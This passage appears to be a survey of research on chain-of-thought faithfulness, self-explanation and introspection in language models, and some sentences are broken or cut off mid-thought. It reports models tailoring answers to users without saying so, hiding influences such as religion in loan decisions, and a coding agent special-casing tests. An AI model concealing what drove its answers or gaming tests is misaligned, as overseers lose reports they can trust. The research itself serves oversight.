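Hint tests are still useful because models released in 2026 respond to some cues, although the strongest models increasingly resist crude hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and showed the model evidence of the user's views. In some runs a short summary stated these views, while in others the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

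Gema and colleagues applied a stricter standard than mention. The chain had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose chains state the decision, the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − V)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference, and the decision to follow it appears in 60% of their chains of thought, then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no mention of that decision.

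All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also followed the cue without saying so more often when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points. All 15 stated the decision more often when the cue was a summary than when it was raw material.

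Some answers may have matched the preference by chance, since each question had only two sides. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had not taken a side when asked without the hint. Given their result, and because agents get much of their information from tools, tests that put the hint in the user's message probably overstate how often an agent would disclose what influenced it.

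Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap in silent following. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that silent following rose for cues in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

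Reading the chain of thought didn't help much either. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, estimate from each transcript how far the answer had been tailored to the user. With the chain of thought, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. That was at most 0.02 higher than its score with only the question and answer.

### What a flip shows

A hint test treats a changed answer as proof that the hint had an effect, but a hint works by changing probabilities. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this on exam questions with models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. If p is the probability of the hinted answer without the hint and p′ its probability with it, their results approximately fit

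log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + s

where s is the average strength of the hint, roughly the same whatever the starting probability. Suppose that s is 2 (an invented value). A hint towards an answer that the model gives 5% of the time raises it to 28%. The same hint raises an answer that the model gives 40% of the time to 83%.

A test that asks each question once without the hint and once with it would record a switch to the hinted answer in about 27% of pairs for the first question and 50% for the second, although the hint is equally strong in both. On the second question, two runs without the hint would show the same switch by chance in 24% of pairs, nearly half as often as with the hint. An explanation that leaves out the hint is not inaccurate when the switch would have happened anyway, because the hint made no difference. Young reduced this problem by making the models choose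 their most probable token each time, which removes most of the randomness but also hides effects too weak to change the top choice.

The shift persisted when Guo and colleagues said the source was inaccurate or attributed the hint to a dog. SmolLM3's chain of thought included "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." A chain like that passes a hint test and may well be faithful, even though the reasoning it discloses is terrible.

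### What a missing mention shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling an explanation unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. An explanation must compress a computation spread across a large network into a few sentences, so it may describe part of the process correctly and leave out the rest, which they call incompleteness.

One study first reproduced the usual result on three small models: at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. It then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. In those cases, the chain had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

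A model's stated reasoning can be a real cause of its answer and still mislead the reader. For example, a professor's opinion could lead a model that would have answered B to write a one-sided argument for D, and that argument could then lead it to answer D. If the argument didn't mention the professor's opinion, it would leave out the most important reason the answer changed. It would therefore fail Barez and colleagues' condition that an explanation disclose every critical factor.

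Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They drew 128 responses to each question. If n of these adopt the hinted answer and c of those n mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts for Google's Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With an answer key in metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option, extra attempts barely helped any of them.

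Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as evidence that the single explanations were incomplete rather than false. But a model that rarely mentions the hint could still reach a 0.9 chance of doing so over 16 attempts. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of the 16 would do so 89% of the time. An investigator who compares 16 explanations would learn about the professor hint, but a user who receives only one probably wouldn't. The results for the metadata and black-squares hints stayed flat as attempts increased, which shows that some influences go unmentioned however many explanations one collects.

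### Causes that nobody planted

A hint test covers one known cause, chosen by the researcher. A model that always reports a professor's opinion may still leave out what matters in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with no hint. A model answers "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, apparently because of a general leaning towards one of those words, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% among models in commercial use, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only a quarter of Chen and colleagues' hints, so a low rate of visible contradiction evidently doesn't mean that a model reports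 its influences.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that searches for causes of a model's decisions that its reasoning doesn't mention. A language model reads 30 examples of a task, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system writes two versions of every application, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decides on both. The system reports a feature if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision differed.

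In a test of Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 loan applications, one such feature was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the version it rejected, and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the version it approved. In a hiring task, five of the seven models tested favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points under at least one way of signalling gender, mostly without citing gender.

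The figure of 12.4% is hard to interpret because each version of an application got only one response, so some decisions may have flipped by chance. Suppose that 10% of the pairs had flipped, 6.85% in favour of the minority religion and 3.15% against. The difference would match the observed 3.7 points, but most of the flips could be noise, in which case an explanation that didn't cite religion would often be right. The experiment shows that religion influenced some decisions and that the reasoning seldom mentioned it. To identify which explanations were unfaithful, someone would have to run each pair many times.

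Another approach is to have experts read the reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, looking for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanation. The specialists judged 23% of the chains with correct answers unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a faithful explanation. The specialists agreed closely with each other, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true reasoning path. A chain with no visible gaps can still omit something that influenced the answer, so the labels show only which chains look unfaithful to an expert.

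### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also explain its answer by giving a counterfactual, a version of the input that would have changed the answer. A user might ask a model to rewrite a film review so that the model would call it negative, then submit the new version to check. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Mind the Gap* with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, and the rewritten texts did not always change the prediction.

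To get reliable explanations, Randl and colleagues asked the model for many changes to the input that might alter its answer, using more randomness than usual, and kept those that did. The resulting explanations are true in a limited sense, since each names a change that alters the answer. The model contributes useful guesses, but the explanations are reliable because those guesses are checked. Randl and colleagues found this procedure on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

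### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation that names what drove a decision should help someone predict decisions about similar cases. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs, with or without the model's explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used simulatability to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

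The study used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six were for predicting heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, whether an employee was likely to leave, and whether a bank customer was likely to accept an offer. Of these six, only the employee dataset was synthetic. The seventh presented moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first six, both cases in a pair came from the dataset and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Using existing records avoids the absurd combinations that automatic editing can produce, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

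The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, received that case, the answer and the second case, and predicted the tested model's answer to the second case. It made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results from five different predictors.

The raw gain in accuracy is hard to compare across models, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) divides the gain by the room available:

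NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

On balance, the explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean they made predictions worse.

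All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. Larger models did better in the Qwen 3 family, but not consistently in the others:

| Family | NSG of each model, from smallest or least capable to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
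| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Mayne and colleagues suggest that model size matters only up to a modest level of capability. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users (135 words on average) helped predictors more than the full chains of thought (722 words), perhaps because the models were prompted to include only what mattered in the explanations.

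Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% across all models for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations about the dilemmas scored −30.4%, so predictors would have done better to ignore them.

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. That principle implies continuing straight even if the men and women change places, but when they did, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also reversed its choice. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but both models' choices are consistent with sparing the women.

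Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors give the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list, most often with the smallest. The label is a little too strong, because the count doesn't exclude cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

In the census task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't, but were 1.6 times as common when the people differed in education. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble putting complicated judgements into words and aren't hiding prejudice. This pattern is an average, and there are exceptions. In one census case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status, although its prediction changed when these did.

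### How much of the gain comes from the model itself

An explanation might help a predictor even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations cut this to 12% to 20%. Perhaps any sensible argument for the original answer would have reduced these errors.

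Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The score fell in every family, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9%, and the replacements scored 31.7%. They interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than an equally equipped outsider can.

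The substitutes scored 88% to 95% as high as the originals. Most of what a predictor learned from an explanation was therefore available from another capable model that had seen only the question and the answer. This makes the originals' scores weaker evidence of self-knowledge, but no weaker as evidence that the explanations are useful. A customer who wants to know how a loan model would treat a slightly different application benefits from a good explanation whichever model wrote it.

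The benefit also depends on which model is the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weakest predictor, Qwen3-32B, from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised that of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Better predictors can infer more without explanations. If this pattern continues, the same explanations will score lower as predictors improve, even though they are no less faithful.

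### What good prediction leaves open

A simulatability test gives an explanation credit for helping someone predict the model's answers, even if it describes the wrong mechanism. Suppose a model estimates people's incomes from their education but always cites their occupation. In census records, people with more education tend to have certain occupations, so someone who trusts the explanation will often predict the model's answers correctly. To expose the error, testers would have to change education while keeping occupation fixed, and score those cases separately.

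Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 is a more extreme example. An observer who believed that it carried digits would predict its answer to 36 + 60 perfectly, since carrying and the model's real method both give 96. (The explanation wouldn't raise the score, as the observer could have predicted 96 without it.)

NSG can also penalise an honest explanation. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had selected a case arbitrarily because the task required a choice. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gave the predictor no basis for a prediction. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that NSG cannot credit an explanation for admitting uncertainty.

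Finally, the score averages over cases where the models had no obvious reason to misreport. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is faithful, or that explanations would be as informative if a model had something to conceal.

### Objections to testing, and a different standard

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. They question whether a test can attribute a changed answer to a changed input, since the answer might have varied anyway, and even a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can alter it. They add that asking for an explanation may itself affect the decision. They also doubt tests that delete words from the input, because a model may fall back on what it learned in training. Models have continued to assign a sentiment to texts after experimenters removed every word that expressed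 one.

A researcher can meet the objection that answers vary by running each version many times and comparing rates instead of single answers, as the purchasing manager did. Mayne and colleagues used repeated runs to find out how much of the predictors' remaining error was due to randomness in the models. They calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. This score was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, against a measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, against 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the measured score and a perfect score for Qwen, and about a seventh for Gemma.

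Detecting sensitivity to wording requires several phrasings of the same question, each run often enough to separate the effect of the phrasing from chance. Mayne and colleagues made a small check of this by addressing Qwen3-32B in three professional roles, such as physician or cardiologist, on three datasets. The scores were 26.3%, 27.4% and 29.9%, and the differences were within the margin of error. The average was stable, but individual answers may have changed, and the check didn't test the effect of stray commas.

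Asking for an explanation may alter a model's answers. Researchers can measure how much the request changes the rate of each answer by comparing many answers given with it to many given without it. This comparison doesn't make an explanation written under one prompt valid for a decision made under the other, so a company that wants to explain its system's real decisions has to test the prompt it uses. Sampling many answers also doesn't resolve the objection to deleting words, because if a model ignores the deletion every time, the result will be precise but won't measure the effect of removing the information. Replacing one realistic case with another, as Mayne and colleagues did, is a better remedy.

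Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They suggest experiments that compare the decisions people make with and without explanations, measuring accuracy, time taken and harmful departures from good advice. In medicine, they would have the model set out evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model arrived at it. The paper reports no trials of these ideas.

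They describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The doctor can use a sound argument whatever produced it, but the claim does hold for anyone who wants to change what the system does. A manager who believed the analyst agent would press the supplier about late deliveries, while the research agent went on adding the kind of remark that was causing rejections.

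## Does a model know the causes of its behaviour better than an observer, and can training help?

Asking the analyst agent "why?" is a useful shortcut only if the agent has information about its decision that an outsider reading the same trace lacks. Mayne and colleagues found a small sign of such information, since models' own explanations helped predictors slightly more than other models' explanations did. Sarkar argues that models have no such information, because an explanation is just another run of the model. Sarkar proposes that chatbots answer "why?" by saying that they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the output to help users judge it.

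The second run can access much of the information about the first, contrary to what that argument assumes. Both runs use the same parameters, and the second run takes in the whole conversation so far. In standard language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change them. When the analyst agent begins its reply to the manager, the activations that led to the rejection are still there, and the model can use them to produce each new token. Another company's chatbot reading the same trace would compute different activations.

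This makes access possible, but doesn't show that models use it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said that it added numbers by carrying digits, the activity for its real method was available to it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that such failures occur partly because ordinary training rewards accurate statements about the world but not about the model itself.

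### Comparing a model with an outsider

Li uses the term "introspective interpretability" for methods that make models describe themselves faithfully, and sets three requirements for calling a model introspective. Suppose a medical model diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it. The first requirement is self-consistency, which means the model's account must match its behaviour or its internal workings, so it must report the suggestion's influence. The second is causality. If further training makes the model less suggestible, its account should change too, and if training changes the account, the behaviour should also change. The third is privileged access, which means the model must describe itself more accurately than an outsider that has equal resources and the same inputs and outputs.

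Without the third requirement, a model could pass by reading its own output as an outside observer would. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) illustrates this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A model that has just written a garbled sentence may correctly report that its temperature is high, but any other model could guess this from the sentence. The report counts as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the other model's guess.

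Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this idea into the standard test. Researchers train model A on examples of A's behaviour, train model B on the same examples, and ask both about new cases. The measure of privileged access is

accuracy of A in predicting A − accuracy of B in predicting A

They then swap the models' roles, so that one model's greater general ability can't explain an advantage in both directions.

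Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 questions about answers that a model had not yet given, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. The models couldn't write a chain of thought. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Extra data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

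The researchers next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its predictions had therefore moved with its behaviour, in line with Li's causality requirement.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models partly simulate themselves, working out the beginning of an answer internally and then reading off its second letter. This would fit their finding that the models did no better than simple guessing at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, both of which depend on a long response. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway their own answers, a question much closer to self-explanation.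 Llama scored 74.5% when predicting its own behaviour, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama's.

### Reports about internal activity

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, directly tested whether models can describe how they work, which predicting a letter doesn't require. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: which inputs activate an internal feature, how replacing certain activations affects the output, and how removing part of the input affects it. Interpretability tools and experiments supplied the correct answers. The researchers report that, on all three, models explained themselves better than other models explained them.

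The results for features show what that advantage is. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference description. A second test measured how well descriptions of whole activations predicted the target's activity on other text.

| Model giving the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
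| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target explained itself better than the larger model and the unrelated one did, but its predecessor explained it just as well. Closely related models encode information in similar ways, and Li and colleagues find that a model explains another better the more similar the two are. The larger Llama and Qwen also needed an extra layer to translate the target's activations into their own format. Starting the 70B model with a better translation layer removed most of its disadvantage in explaining features, but much less of its disadvantage in explaining whole activations. The apparent self-knowledge here is therefore largely an ability to read the format. Self-explanation is still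 useful, because it needed less than 1% of the training data to match a method that looked up the most similar known feature.

These models had all received special training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without it by asking them, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

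Lindsey used concept injection to test whether models have privileged access without being trained for it. An experimenter adds activity that represents a concept to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. Models can name some of the injected concepts. If a model does so before its own output has revealed the concept, someone reading the transcript could not have done the same, so the result is good evidence of some access. It is weaker evidence that models can explain their behaviour, because noticing a concept is different from knowing what it caused. Activation oracles likewise did well on planted secrets but not on the causes of ordinary mistakes. The survey calls the overall evidence on privileged access "mixed".

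### Making the explanation a cause

Roy and colleagues proposed Causal Self-Talk, a way to get faithful explanations that doesn't depend on looking back. An agent produces a message about itself, receives that message later, and learns to act on it. They built the method into agents that learned by trial and reward in a simulated three-dimensional world.

Suppose such an agent is searching a house and produces the message "The object is in the kitchen". If training has worked, changing "kitchen" to "bedroom" will make the agent go to the bedroom. The message then meets the causal standard of faithfulness, and people can also use it to steer the agent in terms they understand. However, the agent can still respond to things its messages leave out, so the stated reason may not be the only one.

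A language-model agent that writes notes to itself has the same loop, but in ordinary use nothing in its training ensures that its later steps depend on the notes. And if a user later asks about a decision, the model still has to describe something that has already happened.

### Training on the results of experiments

One way to teach that skill is to run experiments on a model and train it on the results. Karvonen and colleagues did this with CHIVE, the system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to discover what causes it. Claude Opus ran 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B for about $26,000. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, to test whether the method works without a stronger model to learn from.

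Each investigation supplied two kinds of training example, both posed as follow-up questions about the model's own transcript. In counterfactual prediction, the model reads a description of one edit to the prompt and answers yes or no to whether it would change the behaviour. In open-ended explanation, the model explains why it behaved as it did in a report that lists causes, experiments that support them and hypotheses that failed. For Gemma's randomNum mistake, the report identifies the parameter names as the cause and cites the renaming experiment.

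Counterfactual prediction carried over to two tests that the training had not covered. In one, a user described a moral dispute and hinted at an answer by saying who they thought was wrong. In the other, an exam question came with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The table gives the share of "yes" answers. A model that was always right would score 100% where the hint had changed its answer and 0% where it hadn't.

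| Who answers | Opinion: mattered | Opinion: didn't | Exam cue: mattered | Exam cue: didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

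Before training, the small model nearly always answered yes and the large one nearly always answered no, so their answers were not very useful. Training helped both, though the large model still denied most of the influence. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript and no training on either model, did better in three of the four comparisons. On new CHIVE investigations, including some from an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour, both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus on the scale where guessing scores 0.5.

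Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier case in which training in causal self-report carried over this way to a wholly new setting. They cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

A user would want an open-ended explanation, because it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test, but the results for these explanations were weak. Karvonen and colleagues asked the models why they had given an answer, and counted an explanation as correct if it cited the hint when the hint had mattered and left it out otherwise. The only clear gain was in the large model, whose accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus.

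In the moral disputes, training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's explanations that cited the user's opinion from 1% to 84% in cases where the opinion had mattered, and from 1% to 82% in cases where it had made no difference. The model had learned to cite the opinion whether or not it had mattered, so its explanations were no better at telling the cases apart. A test that counted only the cases where the opinion had mattered, as most hint tests do, would have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

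On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The format may have encouraged this, since the reports in the training data give measured rates, and a model that learns to write such reports will produce figures for experiments nobody has run.

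Karvonen and colleagues then tested for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and did the same with examples of Llama's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model that produced it. All four trained predictors approached or matched Opus. So the training taught the predictors something about how each model tends to behave, but another model could learn it equally well from the same examples.

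### Noticing an influence and mentioning it

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations mention what influenced its answers and leave out what didn't. The researchers changed prompts by adding a single word or a biased suggestion. One prompt asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the prompt says Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a model might switch its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy, but would leave it out if the answer hadn't changed. The researchers measured the correlation between an addition's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. The correlation is 0 for a model that always or never mentions the added word and 1 for a perfect match.

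They first trained models on correct yes-or-no answers to whether the added text had changed their decision. For added words, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. Yet when asked to explain their decisions, the same models often gave generic accounts or denied that the word had any effect. The models had learned to detect an influence when asked about it by name, but not to report it when explaining their decisions.

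Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it correct ones, did better at this. The reward was

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the added text exactly when that text changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

After training, the correlation between a factor's influence on the model's decision and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all between kinds of influence. Llama trained on added words scored 0.18 on biased suggestions, but Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model showed any in the other direction. A model trained to explain one kind of influence may therefore still omit another. Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured influence only once, before training, so some of the gain may come from the models' decisions drifting towards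 the old measurements.

That flaw affects most training of this kind, since a model changes while it learns to explain itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens to the explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour while minimising

explanation error + λ × drift from original behaviour

where λ sets how strongly training penalises drift. Some drift remained. In cases where the original and the current model called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Nobody had given it labels for that behaviour. Without the penalty, the effect reversed and the explanations fitted the original model better.

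An activation-patching experiment suggests why. Guo, Ruis and colleagues copied activations between prompts and found that the copies that shifted the answer most also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is unsurprising because the request for an explanation contains the original question, but the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is the best evidence in these training studies that an explanation can depend on the same computation as the answer. The experiment covered narrow questions about one known cue, and the researchers don't claim that the model has complete access to its workings. In tests with different learning rates, they also found an exception to their account of when answers and explanations become coupled.

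Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried something simpler. For each text that a model classified, they found the word w whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer ŷ:

influence of w = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | text without w)

They then trained the model to name that word. An explanation passed if removing the word it named changed the classification. For a 13-billion-parameter model judging the sentiment of short posts, the pass rate rose from 14% to 26%. Even the best single word passed in only about 30% of the training examples, since many texts contain several words that support the same classification. Models trained to name a word also got better at deleting or replacing it correctly, and the training carried over to explanations of several words. A few combinations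 of model and task got worse.

### Confessing what happened

Some training teaches models to report what they did more than why they did it. OpenAI has trained models to confess to their failures, and other researchers have trained them to admit hidden objectives. A confession can be useful without explaining causes. If a coding agent admits that it special-cased the tests instead of fixing the program, its user knows what to repair. But the agent could honestly admit this and still be wrong about which instruction or pressure led it to special-case the tests. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* makes a related point, that a model's honest reports can be no better than its self-knowledge, and that it can sincerely misdescribe its actions.

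A method from November 2026 trains a model to make accurate claims about itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an observer role in addition to the usual user and assistant roles. The observer runs on the same parameters as the assistant but refers to it in the third person, and the assistant never receives what the observer writes. In half of the main training examples, the observer predicted what the assistant would do next. In the other half, it answered questions about a response the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to adopt the tone of a disappointed museum educator. A penalty on drift kept the assistant's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

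The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of problem behaviour that its training hadn't targeted. In some tests, the observer only had to judge what had happened, such as whether the assistant had lied about running code. In others, it had to judge causes. In one of these, a user gave an opinion on a moral dispute, and the observer had to judge whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion without that opinion. In another, the assistant estimated a quantity, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes, and the observer had to predict whether the estimate would shift if a donation to a good or bad cause depended on it. The average scores were as follows, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing.

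| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant, asked directly without training | 0.776 |

The observer's largest gains came on the two causal tests, the moral disputes and the estimates. Separating the roles seems to help, perhaps because an assistant that has just made a false claim tends to stand by it. Training the observer also improved the assistant's direct answers about itself, from 0.776 to 0.892, although the researchers can't say why.

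The scores cover one model and only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and those for cheating on coding tasks come from only 40 examples. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score dropped to 0.823, level with GLM-5.3. Nobody scored the explanations the observer wrote in its own words, a task on which the CHIVE training had weaker results. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since that could teach the assistant to evade it.

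### Why the results disagree

To test whether the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's parameters, the researchers trained two larger models from other families, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same examples. These models scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer. A comparison of the main tests shows that this contradicts the CHIVE result.

| Work | What the model had to report | The model itself | Others trained on the same examples |
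|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A simple property of a short answer | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or challenge would sway it | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | What activates an internal feature | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen), 77.0 (its predecessor) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behaviour | Level with the outsider | Level with the model itself |
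| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Misconduct and undue influence | 0.907 | 0.684, 0.647 |

Part of the disagreement may come from how closely each question relates to what the model is computing. A feature is part of the model's own activity, and the second letter of an answer is available almost as soon as the model starts to respond. It is much harder for a model to simulate internally whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs across many long responses. A model that can't do this has to rely on general knowledge of how it usually behaves, which an outsider can learn from examples.

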